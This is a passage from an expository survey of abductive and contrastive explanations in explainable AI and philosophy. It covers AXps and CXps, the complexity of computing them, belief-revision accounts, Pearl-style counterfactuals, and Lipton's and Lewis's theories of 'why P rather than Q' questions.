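| Lending | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 157 | 1.0 |
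| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 27 | 0.1 |
| German (credit) | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 748 | 16.9 |
| Spambase (email) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 75 | 2.9 |

On every dataset there were more CXps than AXps, and the CXps were shorter. They suggest that people may therefore prefer CXps.

CXps are not always shorter than AXps. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the same method to finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time and accept or reject it. One of the paper's automata accepts "bccc" and "abcd" but rejects "accc". Changing the first character of "accc" is enough to get it accepted, and so is changing the second and fourth together. The hitting sets are therefore the first and second characters, and the first and fourth. The automaton rejects every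 four-letter string that begins with "ac" or that begins with "a" and ends with "c". Across the paper's experiments there were again more CXps than AXps, an average of 255 against 50, but the CXps were longer, with 15 characters against 11.

Complete lists make it possible to score each feature by the share of AXps that contain it. Ana's guarantor scores 1, and her income and job score 0.5 each. Unlike the result of the deletion algorithm, these scores don't depend on the order in which a program tests the features.

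Complete lists can be enormous, however. Suppose a bank offers 20 separate routes to approval, each requiring its own two documents, and an applicant has none of the 40. There are 20 CXps, one for each route. An AXp must name one missing document from every route, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, AXps. An applicant with all 40 documents has 20 AXps and 1,048,576 CXps. One list grows this way whenever the explanations of the other kind have no features in common, as Cuartas Granada and colleagues point out. The short list determines the long one, but no algorithm can write out a million sets quickly. In their tests, about 1,000 maze-path problems reached the ten-minute limit.

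*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* applies the procedure to concepts in an image instead of features. This 2026 paper assumes that the model responds monotonically to erasing concepts, so a single run of the model can replace each call to a solver.

### Which kind is harder to compute

We can show that a change works by giving one *witness*, an input that has the new values and receives a different decision. Anyone can check a witness by running the classifier once. But we have to rule out every counterexample to show that a set of features is sufficient.

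For a classifier that runs quickly, the question "can changing these features alter the decision?" is in NP, the class of problems where a quick check can confirm a "yes". The question "do these features guarantee the decision?" is in coNP, where a quick check can confirm a "no". Answering either question about one set of features also answers the other question about the remaining features, as in the rows of Ana's table, so a solver does the same search for both.

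The two kinds of explanation do differ in how many solver calls it takes to find one. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, a program can find one CXp with a number of calls that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. It can check whether changing at most half of the features would be enough, then keep halving the range of possible sizes. In the worst case, every known method for finding one AXp needs a number of calls at least proportional to the number of features.

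In practice, the difference in computing time can be small. Ignatiev and colleagues used deletion to find both kinds of explanation in their 2026 tests of conjunctive counterfactuals. The median time on tree ensembles was 0.18 seconds for a CXp and 0.27 seconds for an AXp.

The difficulty also depends on the model and its representation. Marques-Silva reports that listing all the CXps of a decision tree's decision takes polynomial time. This makes sense because each leaf with a different class yields at most one CXp. Finding one AXp for a deterministic finite automaton also takes polynomial time. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that finding one AXp is PSPACE-hard when we have only a regular expression, a compact pattern for the accepted strings, and let each freed character become any string. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

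The contrast is sharper for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store labelled examples and give a new input the majority label among the k examples closest to it. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) study whether certain features guarantee the label and whether some input within a given distance gets a different label. Their results hold for fixed odd k.

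| Features and distance | k | Do these features guarantee the label? | Is there a different label within this distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| real numbers, straight-line distance | any | polynomial | polynomial |
| real numbers, sum of the differences | 1 | polynomial | NP-complete |
| real numbers, sum of the differences | 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| yes or no, number of differences | 1 | polynomial | NP-complete |
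| yes or no, number of differences | 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

Straight-line distance is easier because the points equally far from two examples form a flat surface. The inputs with a given label then make up a limited number of flat-sided regions, which standard optimisation methods can search.

When k is 1 and the features are yes-or-no questions, a program can test sufficiency by trying one candidate for each negative example. The candidate keeps the input's fixed features and takes the example's values for the free ones. To see why this is enough, suppose the input has a positive label, and another input that matches it on the fixed features has a negative one. The second input's nearest example must be negative. If copying that example's values into the free features changes r values, the second input moves r steps closer to that example and at most r steps closer to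 any other, so its label stays negative.

Such a candidate may be very far from the original input. It shows that changing the free features can change the label, but not how few changes are enough, which is the NP-complete question.

The deletion procedure can find a CXp in polynomial time, as it can an AXp, because the same test determines whether a set of features can change the label. Finding the nearest case is hard, and for yes-or-no features this means finding the smallest CXp. Finding a smallest AXp is also hard. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for k = 1, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for yes-or-no features when k is 3 or more.

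These results describe the worst case. For k = 1, general-purpose solvers found explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. In one case, changing 13 of an image's 784 pixels would turn a "4" into a "9".

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem lets us work out every CXp from the complete list of AXps, and vice versa. But a single AXp can't replace a CXp, because we learn from it only that every CXp shares a feature with it. Suppose Carla, like Ana, has no guarantor and no steady job, but does have a good income. "You had no guarantor and no steady job" is an AXp for both women. A steady job would get Carla the loan but would not be enough for Ana, because Carla's CXps are {G} and {J} while Ana's are {G} and {I, J}. The bank could send both of them this same correct, minimal explanation, and neither could tell from it whether to look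 for a job. Ana could tell only if the bank also sent her second AXp.

Even complete lists of AXps and CXps don't include the new feature values that would change a decision, so two decisions can have identical lists but need different counterfactual explanations. On both mild and freezing days, for example, the outing classifier recommends the cinema to a friend who likes reading. On each day the CXps are {temperature} and {activity}, and the only AXp contains both features. But to change the recommendation by changing the activity, the friend would have to prefer climbing on the mild day and skiing on the freezing one.

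The lists don't record distances either, beyond the number of features that change. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the theorem still holds if we consider only inputs within some distance of the instance, as long as the same limit applies to both kinds of explanation. In their three-feature example, the only ordinary AXp contains all three features, so each feature is a CXp by itself. If the changes can total at most 1, the only CXp is {x₁}. Someone who derived CXps from the ordinary AXp would wrongly expect a small change to x₂ or x₃ to be enough.

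A single CXp can lead to an AXp, but one that explains the case after the change. If Carla gets a steady job, the bank approves her, and the AXp for that approval is {I, J}. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) prove that the new decision always has an AXp containing every changed feature. The other features in it, here Carla's income, are the ones she must keep. The result depends on the change being minimal. When they computed AXps for cases suggested by DiCE, a popular counterfactual tool, 22.6% of the AXps for tree ensembles left out at least one changed feature.

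The theorem also assumes that any different decision will do, and it can fail when someone asks about one particular alternative.

Finally, it doesn't carry over to classical abduction, where the hypotheses may be false. In the example of the car that will not start although its lights work, we can hold the theory and "the car starts" fixed, and treat "the battery is flat" and "the tank is empty" as optional. Each optional formula on its own contradicts the fixed ones, because the car would not start, so each is a minimal unsatisfiable subset. But only the empty tank is an explanation, because a flat battery also contradicts the theory itself, which includes the fact that the lights are on. Ana's case avoids this problem because her answers are all true of her and so cannot contradict the rule.

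Hitting sets can still guide a search for unknown hypotheses if the solver tests each candidate for consistency. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes solvers that do this with a search tree based on Reiter's.

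## Accounts that combine abduction and counterfactuals

Where hypotheses may be false, as in classical abduction, researchers have connected abduction and counterfactuals in two other ways. One is to define an abductive explanation with conditionals such as "if it had rained, the grass would be wet". The other is to use abduction as the first step in determining whether a counterfactual is true.

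### Explanation as a conditional about belief

Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, argued that requiring an explanation to entail what it explains is too strict. "The sprinkler was on" can explain why the grass is wet but doesn't entail it, since somebody may have covered the lawn. The requirement also fails for outcomes that contradict the background theory, which are often the ones people most urgently want explained.

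Their account starts from an agent, which can be a person or a program. The agent has a set of beliefs and ranks possible worlds by plausibility, with the worlds that fit all its beliefs at the top. They write A ⇒ B when

**B is true in all the most plausible worlds in which A is true**

This has the same form as Lewis's condition, but plausibility to the agent replaces similarity to the actual world. *Abduction As Belief Revision*, a shorter version by Boutilier and Becher from 1993, interprets the conditional by the *Ramsey test*, which says that an agent should accept "if A, then B" when changing its beliefs just enough to accept A would lead it to believe B.

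A sentence α is a *predictive explanation* of an outcome β if it meets three conditions:

- *Status:* the agent believes both α and β, disbelieves both, or has no opinion on either.
- *Prediction:* α ⇒ β. If the agent believed the explanation, it would believe the outcome.
- *Absence:* not-β ⇒ not-α. If the agent believed that the outcome was absent, it would believe that the explanation was false.

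Suppose a gardener believes that it hasn't rained, that the sprinkler is off, and that the lawn is dry and uncovered. In the most plausible worlds where it rains, the lawn is uncovered as usual and gets wet, so rain would explain wet grass, as would the sprinkler. Rain together with a covered lawn would not explain it, because the grass would stay dry. Adding a fact to an explanation of this kind can therefore stop it from being an explanation, whereas adding a premise never invalidates an entailment. The absence condition adds nothing here, because the gardener already believes that the grass is dry and that it hasn't rained.

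Now suppose she believes that it rained, that the sprinkler stayed off and that the grass is wet. The prediction condition is now useless, because accepting something she already believes changes none of her beliefs. Even "grass is green" would pass as an explanation of the wet grass. The absence condition is stricter. If she supposed that the grass was dry, she would conclude that it hadn't rained, but not that the sprinkler had been on. Rain therefore explains the wet grass, and "the sprinkler stayed off" does not.

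Boutilier and Becher prove that for outcomes the agent already believes, the absence condition agrees with a more intuitive test. In this test, the gardener suspends her belief that the grass is wet and checks whether accepting that it rained would restore that belief.

| Agent's attitude to the outcome | Condition to check, given the same status | Why the other adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| disbelieves it | prediction | supposing the outcome absent changes no beliefs |
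| has no opinion | either | the two conditions are equivalent |
| believes it | absence | supposing the explanation true changes no beliefs |

This definition gives different explanations from AXps in the loan example. Suppose we hold the lending rule fixed and treat a row as more plausible the fewer of the applicant's answers it changes. The most plausible row in which Ana is approved is then the one with only a guarantor. "No guarantor" is false in that row, so it explains her refusal by itself, although not every applicant without a guarantor would be refused. "No steady job" is still true in that row, so it doesn't explain her refusal by itself. Ana's other answers are treated as background assumptions, like the gardener's assumption that nobody has covered the lawn.

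The usual counterfactual test removes a supposed cause and checks whether the outcome changes. The absence condition instead removes the outcome and checks what else would have been different. In Ben's two most plausible refusals, he lacks a guarantor and either his income or his job. "He has a guarantor" is false in both, so it explains his approval. "He has a good income and a steady job" is also false in both, so it is another explanation, but his income alone is not, because he keeps it in one of them. The definition therefore identifies both of his sufficient reasons. The usual test would miss them, because he would still have been approved if only one of them had been false.

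What counts as an explanation also depends on what the agent considers normal. If the lawn is usually covered and it usually rains, the natural explanation for wet grass is that someone removed the cover, and the rain is a background condition. Boutilier and Becher welcome this because people choose causes in much the same way.

Boutilier and Becher also define a weaker kind of explanation, the *might explanation*, for outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Accepting a might explanation makes the outcome possible without predicting it. For example, Fred usually shops at the nearest of three supermarkets, but a friend meets him at one of the others. His dislike of the service at the nearest one would help to explain this, though it would equally have explained a trip to the third. Reiter's diagnoses without fault models are similar.

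### Conditionals about belief and about the world

Boutilier and Becher concede that their relation isn't causal. When the gardener believes both that it rained and that the grass is wet, the wet grass explains the rain just as well as the rain explains the wet grass. This is the flagpole problem again, and it arises because a conditional about belief doesn't distinguish evidence from causes. Boutilier and Becher suggest that a theory of actions and interventions could separate the two. For example, wetting the grass with a hose doesn't make it rain.

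*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) illustrates the difference with a sprinkler that a weather sensor turns on whenever it is sunny. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that it is sunny, but switching the sprinkler on by hand will not make it sunny. "If the sprinkler were on, it would be sunny" is therefore reliable for inferring the weather from the sprinkler, but not for predicting what switching it on will do.

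The absence condition faces the same difficulty. Drying the lawn would not undo the rain, so "if the grass were dry, it would not have rained" is false as a claim about the effects of drying it. The sentence makes sense only if we reason from the effect back to its cause, which philosophers call *backtracking*. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the usual causal approach, which keeps the background conditions and changes a causal law to make the "if" clause true. Backtracking changes the background conditions instead and leaves the laws intact, as when the gardener assumes that rain still wets grass and concludes that it would not have rained.

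Ordinary speakers seem to use both readings. In *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann discuss Bill, who is not carrying an umbrella on a dry day. "If Bill were carrying an umbrella, it would not be raining" is true if we imagine handing him one, since that can't change the weather. But many people will hesitate to accept it, because rain is the obvious reason Bill would have an umbrella. They report experiments in which this need to explain the "if" clause affected how people interpreted counterfactuals.

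So a counterfactual sentence can legitimately be read as a conditional about belief, but that reading doesn't support the same conclusions as a conditional about the world. The gardener can use the absence condition to decide which of her beliefs go together, but not to decide how to keep the grass dry, because for that she needs to know what would happen if she changed something.

### Degrees of belief and new observations

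The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also defined reasons by their effect on belief, but he used degrees of belief. For Spohn, α is a reason for β if believing α more firmly would lead the agent to believe β more firmly. Williams and Foo developed this idea with Maurice Pagnucco and Brailey Sims in *Determining Explanations using Transmutations*. They rank every sentence by how firmly the agent believes it, with zero for sentences the agent doesn't believe. Changing one rank may require changing others, and a *transmutation* is a way of making these changes. They choose one that changes each rank as little as possible.

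With this choice, Spohn's reasons are closely related to Boutilier and Becher's explanations. The main difference is that Williams and Foo drop the strict status condition, so a sentence the agent does not believe can be a reason for one that it does. They can also rank explanations of outcomes the agent already believes, which Boutilier and Becher can't do because, in their account, everything an agent believes is equally plausible to it. Williams and Foo prefer the explanation that can raise the outcome's rank the most. If the gardener believes both that it drizzled and that a pipe burst, the better explanation is the one that could make her surer that the grass is wet.

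Peter Gärdenfors's earlier translation of Spohn's idea had trouble with beliefs that have several reasons. It counted α as a reason for β if the agent would stop believing β if they gave up α. Someone with two good reasons for β would still believe it after giving up either one, so neither would count. The same problem arose in Ben's case, with documents instead of beliefs.

Pagnucco also studied *abductive expansion*, in which an agent responds to a new observation by adding a hypothesis that, together with its other beliefs, entails the observation. If no such hypothesis exists, the agent's beliefs don't change. In the standard theory of belief change, the agent simply adds the observation itself. *But Not Because You Said So!* (Bayerkuhnlein, Özçep and Wolter, 2026) extended abductive expansion to *belief bases*, which list an agent's explicit beliefs separately from their consequences.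 In the paper's opening example, someone sees that stones sink and wood floats, and accepts these observations by adopting Archimedes' principle.

When there are several explanations, the agent selects those it prefers and adds only what they have in common. Suppose the gardener's base contains the rules that rain wets the grass and that the sprinkler does too, and she considers the two explanations equally good. They have nothing in common, so she adds nothing, and her base doesn't entail that the grass is wet even though she can see that it is. Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues accept this result because later observations may settle which explanation is right. This caution is sensible with a rumour but seems excessive with a direct observation.

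Firm beliefs can also block every explanation. If the gardener is convinced that it didn't rain and that the sprinkler was off, she must suspend at least one of these beliefs before she can explain the wet grass. If she suspends the belief about rain, she can adopt rain as her explanation. However, the method again relies on entailment, so it doesn't handle exceptions such as the covered lawn as easily as Boutilier and Becher's account does.

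### Abduction as the first step

Judea Pearl uses abduction to evaluate counterfactuals. He starts from a structural model, in which *background variables* get their values from outside the model. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl says that such a model is more compact than the possible-worlds account because a few equations can replace a similarity ranking over every world.

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, set out Pearl's procedure in three steps:

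1. *Abduction:* use the evidence to infer the background variables.
2. *Action:* give the variable in the "if" clause its new value, overriding whatever normally determines it.
3. *Prediction:* work out the consequences, keeping the background inferred from the evidence.

Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when its switch is up and there is power. The lamp is lit, so we infer by abduction that there is power. We then set the switch to down in the model and leave the power on. The model predicts that the lamp is dark, so "if the switch had been down, the lamp would have been dark" is true.

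This prediction would have been the same without abduction, because a lamp with its switch down is dark whether or not there is power. But suppose a fan on the same circuit runs exactly when its own switch is on and there is power. The fan is off, and we ask whether it would have run if someone had switched it on. We infer from the lit lamp that there is power, so the fan would have run. Without abduction, we know only that the fan's switch is on in the imagined case, so we can't determine whether the fan runs.

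If we add the new fact, "the lamp's switch is down", to everything we have observed, it contradicts "the lamp is lit", and nothing useful follows from a contradiction. Abduction avoids the conflict by keeping what we inferred about the background from the evidence and letting the observed result change.

In a probabilistic model, skipping abduction can produce a plausible but wrong answer. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, describe a road beside a field with a sprinkler. The probability that it is spring or summer is 0.5. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.7 in spring or summer and is always off in autumn or winter. The probability of rain is 0.1 in spring or summer and 0.6 in autumn or winter. Rain or the sprinkler makes the road slippery. We see that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery, and ask for the probability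 that the road would be slippery if the sprinkler were off.

| Method | Probability of a slippery road |
|---|---|
| infer the season first, then switch the sprinkler off | 0.1 |
| switch the sprinkler off and ignore the evidence | 0.35 |
| switch the sprinkler off, then condition on its being on | undefined |

From the running sprinkler, we infer that it is spring or summer, when the probability of rain is 0.1. Without that inference, we would average over the seasons and get 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. We cannot condition on the sprinkler being on after we have switched it off, because the probability that it is on is then zero.

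*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) draws the same distinction for programs that predict traffic video. An engineer with a recording of a drive may want to know what would have happened if the car had braked while the other road users moved as they did in the recording. A program that predicts only from the earlier footage and the new action answers a different question, because the other road users may move differently in its prediction.

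Abduction adds nothing when every relevant fact is already known. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) observes that a counterfactual question then reduces to a question about an intervention, and that many earlier tests of language models used questions of this kind. Ana's question about a guarantor is also of this kind, because her form gives every feature the rule uses. Abduction would matter if she asked whether a steady job would also have brought her a good income, because the answer might depend on qualifications the form doesn't record.

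The action step distinguishes Pearl's counterfactuals from Boutilier and Becher's conditionals. The textbook section *11.5 Counterfactual Reasoning* uses Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which each shooter can think that the prisoner would have died anyway. Suppose there are two shooters, who fire if and only if the captain gives the order. Both have fired, and the prisoner is dead. In Pearl's method, to find out what would have happened had the first shooter not fired, we infer that the captain gave the order and then stop only the first shooter. The second still fires, so the prisoner still dies.

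Someone who instead revised their beliefs to accept that the first shooter hadn't fired might well conclude that there had been no order and that the prisoner was alive. That is a sensible response to new evidence about what happened, but it doesn't show the first shooter what difference the shot made.

### Counterfactuals in logic programs

Pereira and Saptawijaya carry out Pearl's steps in a logic program without probabilities. The program's abducible statements serve as background variables. For the action step, they add ways to make a statement true directly and to switch off the rules that would normally make it true. This is necessary because nothing follows from the ordinary implication "if a, then b" about what would happen without a.

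Their forest-fire example shows that the truth of a counterfactual can depend on which explanation is chosen in the abduction step. Lightning struck, dry leaves were on the ground and a fire broke out. The program finds two explanations, a storm without a barbecue and a storm with one. The statement "without the lightning, there would have been no fire" is true under the first explanation but false under the second, because the barbecue would have started the fire anyway.

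Evaluating a counterfactual therefore also requires choosing between explanations. Pereira and Saptawijaya prefer the explanation that assumes less, which here is the one without a barbecue. They also mention a sceptical alternative, which accepts a counterfactual only if it holds under every explanation. This alternative seems better when someone's liability depends on the answer, because the barbecue may have happened even if it isn't needed to explain the fire.

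Kiesel and colleagues weigh all the explanations by probability instead of choosing one. They work in ProbLog, a language for logic programs whose basic facts have probabilities. Their method makes two copies of the program that share these facts, then puts the evidence in one copy and the intervention in the other. The sprinkler can be on in the first copy and off in the second without contradiction. Because the facts are shared, what the evidence implies about the season also applies in the second copy. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) proposes another construction intended to make such queries more efficient.

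These methods treat "if a, then b" in a program as "a causes b". Rückschloß and Weitkämper examine when this is justified. To model switching on the sprinkler by hand, they delete the rule that makes it depend on the weather and add the fact that it is on. Rules can also form a loop, as when a fire in either of two neighbouring houses spreads to the other. Read as equations, these rules allow both houses to burn although no fire ever started. The *stable model* semantics, a standard account of what a logic program makes true, rules this out because each fire would have only the other to support it. Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that under this semantics, interventions affect only what lies downstream of them if no loop in the program passes through a negation. A follow-up with the same main title, *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026), covers probabilistic logic programs.

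Logic programs can also compute how someone could reach a counterfactual case. *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (2025) uses s(CASP), a system that answers queries to logic programs by working backwards from a goal. The method first uses rules to find a case with the desired outcome, then looks for a plan that leads from the person's present situation to that case. If the program contains a causal rule that steady jobs bring good incomes, Ana's plan can have just one action, getting a job.

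## What a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" asks for

Suppose Ana asks why the bank refused her a loan but gave one to her friend. If the friend has a good income and a steady job but no guarantor, the natural answer is that Ana has neither the income nor the job. If the friend has only a guarantor, the natural answer is that Ana doesn't have one. Ana's form and the lending rule are the same in both cases, so the answer changes only because she is comparing herself with a different person.

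Ana asks why the bank refused her rather than her friend. Her question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the *fact*, which is true, and Q is the *foil*, which is false. The fact is that the bank refused Ana, and the foil is that it refused her friend. A *contrastive explanation* answers such a question by citing a difference between the fact and the foil.

Foils are useful because every event has too many causes to list. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causal history of a car crash includes an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, says he is unimpressed when students explain a late essay by starting with the Big Bang.

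### How a change of foil changes the answer

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, borrows an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré. An Indian peasant explains a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to stock enough food. Lipton suggests they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, when food stocks were just as low. The lack of stocks may explain why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought.

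People often leave the foil out, which can cause misunderstanding. When a priest asked the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. Following Alan Garfinkel, Gijsbers (2018) points out in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* that Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a good life.

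The same thing can happen with a classifier. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods in pictures, using features such as these:

| Type | Legs | Eyes | Wings | Stinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | 8 | 0 | no |
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | 2 | no |
| Bee | 6 | 5 | 4 | yes |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | 2 | no |

"It has six legs" explains why the program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", but not why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", because flies have six legs too. To explain that choice, the answer has to mention the eyes, which differ between beetles and flies.

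Gijsbers (2011) says in *Explanation and determination* that answers can also imply contrasts. "It dissolved because it was hexed salt" is a bad explanation if it suggests that ordinary salt would not have dissolved. But suppose a sorcerer's apprentice takes the salt from the wrong jar, thinking it is silicon dioxide, and is amazed when it dissolves. "Because it is hexed salt" is then a good answer, since the relevant contrast is between salt and silicon dioxide.

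### Three accounts, tested on the same cases

Philosophers have tested accounts of contrastive explanation on a few standard cases. In one, Smith has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones got paresis if Jones did not have syphilis, but not if both men had it. In another, Lewis visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash's invitation explains this if Oxford did not invite him, but not if it did.

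Smith and Jones could both have got paresis, so the fact and the foil are *compatible* in that case. We usually assume that Lewis could make only one of the two visits, which makes his fact and foil *incompatible*.

In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, Temple (1988) argues that contrastive and ordinary readings of why-questions are equivalent when properly understood. On this view, "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?", and we answer it by explaining why P happened and why Q didn't. This account fits the case of Smith and Jones, where Smith got paresis because he had syphilis and Jones escaped it because he had none. If both had syphilis, Smith's infection wouldn't explain why Jones escaped paresis, so the account correctly rules it out as an answer.

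The account does worse with incompatible foils. If Lewis could make only one visit, going to Monash ensured that he did not go to Oxford, so anything that explains why he went to Monash also explains why he did not go to Oxford. On this account, Monash's invitation would therefore be a good answer even if Oxford had invited him too. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, makes a similar point about the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's majority of the electoral votes explains why he became president and why Hillary Clinton did not. But someone who asks why Trump rather than Clinton became president wants to know why he was the one who won that majority.

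Lipton criticises a related view, the *exclusion model*, on which we explain P and then observe that P ruled out Q. The model fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones. It also implies that switching between foils that are incompatible with P never changes the answer. But if Johnson won a race because it took place at high altitude, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie but not why he beat Williams, who also runs well at altitude.

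Lewis proposes that we answer by citing something in the causal history of P that would not have been in the causal history of Q if Q had happened instead. For example, he can explain why he visited Monash rather than Oxford by citing Monash's invitation, which would not have been among the causes of a visit to Oxford. His liking for good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains does not answer the question, because it would have been among the causes of either visit.

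Lewis also uses this account to resolve a puzzle about chance. People readily explain chance events, yet deny that anything explains why a chance process had one result rather than another. He thinks they are right on both counts. We can answer a plain "why?" by describing what led up to the event. But the other result would have had the same history, so there is no difference between the two histories to explain why one result occurred rather than the other.

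Lipton objects that Lewis's test is too easy to pass. If both men had syphilis, Smith's infection still passes, since it would not have caused Jones's paresis. India's lack of food reserves passes as an explanation of why India rather than Egypt had a famine, even if Egypt had no reserves either. Monash's invitation passes even if Oxford sent one too. Requiring that no cause of the same *kind* would have led to Q makes the test too strict. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, a visit to Oxford would also have required an invitation, so Monash's invitation would fail the test even when it was the only one.

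Lipton bases his own account on John Stuart Mill's method of difference. To find a cause of paresis, Mill would compare someone who has it with a similar person who doesn't, and look for an earlier difference between them. Lipton thinks we should look for the same kind of difference when we explain a contrast. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, quote his *difference condition* from a 1990 paper. The condition requires us to answer "why P rather than Q?" with a cause of P that has no "corresponding event" in the history of not-Q. Unlike Lewis's test, it compares P's history with what actually happened in the foil's case.

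The table applies the three accounts to each case, with the famine's contrast again between India and Egypt.

| Proposed answer | Is it a good answer? | "P and not Q" | Cause of P that would not have caused Q | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis; Jones had none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Smith's syphilis; Jones had it too | no | no | yes | no |
| Monash's invitation; Oxford sent none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
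| Monash's invitation; Oxford sent one too | no | yes | yes | no |
| India's drought; Egypt had none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| India's drought; Egypt had one too | no | no | yes | no |

Only the difference condition gives the right answer in every row. It also works if Bob asks why the company hired Alice rather than him. Both are qualified, so the answer is just that Alice publishes in machine learning and he does not.

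Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. It doesn't define a "corresponding" event. Cambridge did not invite Lewis, but that doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The condition also seems to need two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is only one thermometer.

Lipton also leaves open what to say when there are several differences. Ben has a guarantor, a good income and a steady job, and Ana has none of them. If she asks why the bank approved him rather than her, the difference condition doesn't determine whether to mention one of these differences or all three.

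### Backward counterfactuals

The words "rather than" suggest that the fact and the foil exclude each other, even when both could have happened. Lipton explains this by treating Jones as a stand-in. Ideally we would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that world, so we use a similar person in this one. The aim is to find out what would have been different in Smith's past if he had not got paresis.

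This is a *backward counterfactual*, because it goes from a later change to an earlier one. Most counterfactuals go forward in time, and many are clearly true or false. For example, if nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit. But it is hard to say whether somebody would still have struck the match if it had not lit. The bank's rule leaves the same uncertainty about Ana. If the bank had approved her, she might have had a guarantor, or she might have had a good income and a steady job.

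Lewis argued in 1979 that, on the standard reading of counterfactuals, the past would have been the same even if the present had been different. In a deterministic world, this requires a small "miracle", an event that breaks the actual laws of nature. Lipton finds it incredible that the laws of nature would have been different if a reader had not seen his article.

Lipton adds that Lewis's own account of contrasts requires the past to vary. On that account, Lewis's wish to see friends would have been a cause of a visit to Oxford. For this to be true, Lewis would have had to write different letters and book different tickets, since he could not have done everything just as he did for Monash and still ended up in Oxford. So Lipton holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, which is a form of backtracking.

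A foil makes a backward counterfactual more definite in two ways, which Lipton calls *focussing* and *fixing*. Focussing narrows the alternative. Johnson could have lost the race in many ways, and it is easier to say what would have been different if he had lost to Christie than if he had simply lost.

When we ask why P rather than Q, we hold fixed whatever the history of the fact, P, has in common with that of the foil, Q. If we ask why there was a famine in India rather than in other countries with a drought, we hold the drought fixed and look for something else that could have been different. We don't need to know in advance what the histories share. When we compare Smith with Jones, we hold fixed every similarity between them, including those nobody has noticed.

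Holding shared facts fixed also explains Ana's two conversations. The friend with a good income and a steady job has no guarantor, and neither does Ana. If we hold that fixed, Ana could have got the loan only with a good income and a steady job. The friend with only a guarantor lacks a good income and a steady job, as Ana does, so only the guarantor can change. We can therefore use the foil to choose between Ana's two CXps without any measure of distance or effort. This works only if the foil is similar enough to Ana. Ben has nothing in common with her, so a comparison with him holds nothing fixed and rules out neither CXp.

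### Whether to give a deduction or a contrast

Lipton uses these ideas to compare contrastive explanation with Hempel's deductive-nomological model, on which an explanation entails the outcome with the help of a law. His argument has five premises:

1. Entailment is worth having. If true premises entail an outcome, they show that, in some sense, it had to happen.
2. Outside idealised systems, it is enormously difficult to find premises that are true, explanatory and sufficient. Lipton challenges readers to find them for Lewis's trip to Monash.
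3. A contrast holds everything that the fact and the foil share fixed, so the explanation only has to add what made the difference. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap".
4. Even a successful deduction may not explain the contrast we asked about. A typical derivation of the rise of mercury in a thermometer assumes that the glass stays intact. It may explain why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.
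5. Even when a deduction includes the relevant cause, it doesn't single it out. If the outcome had not happened, at least one premise would have been false, but the deduction doesn't tell us which.

Lipton illustrates the last premise with a car that belches black smoke. Suppose God gives the owner a complete deduction of the smoke from laws and conditions. Many of these conditions are also needed for the car to run, so an owner who removes one may stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to help the owner fix it. Lipton concludes that a contrastive explanation can be preferable even when a full deduction is available.

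Lewis also doubts that a full deduction is the ideal explanation. Hempel had compared an incomplete causal statement to a note saying that there is treasure hidden somewhere. Lewis replies that the treasure is scattered over the sea floor, and that nobody will ever find all of it but every coin is worth having. A deduction gives one complete set of sufficient causes, which may include much that we already know and omit the part we care about.

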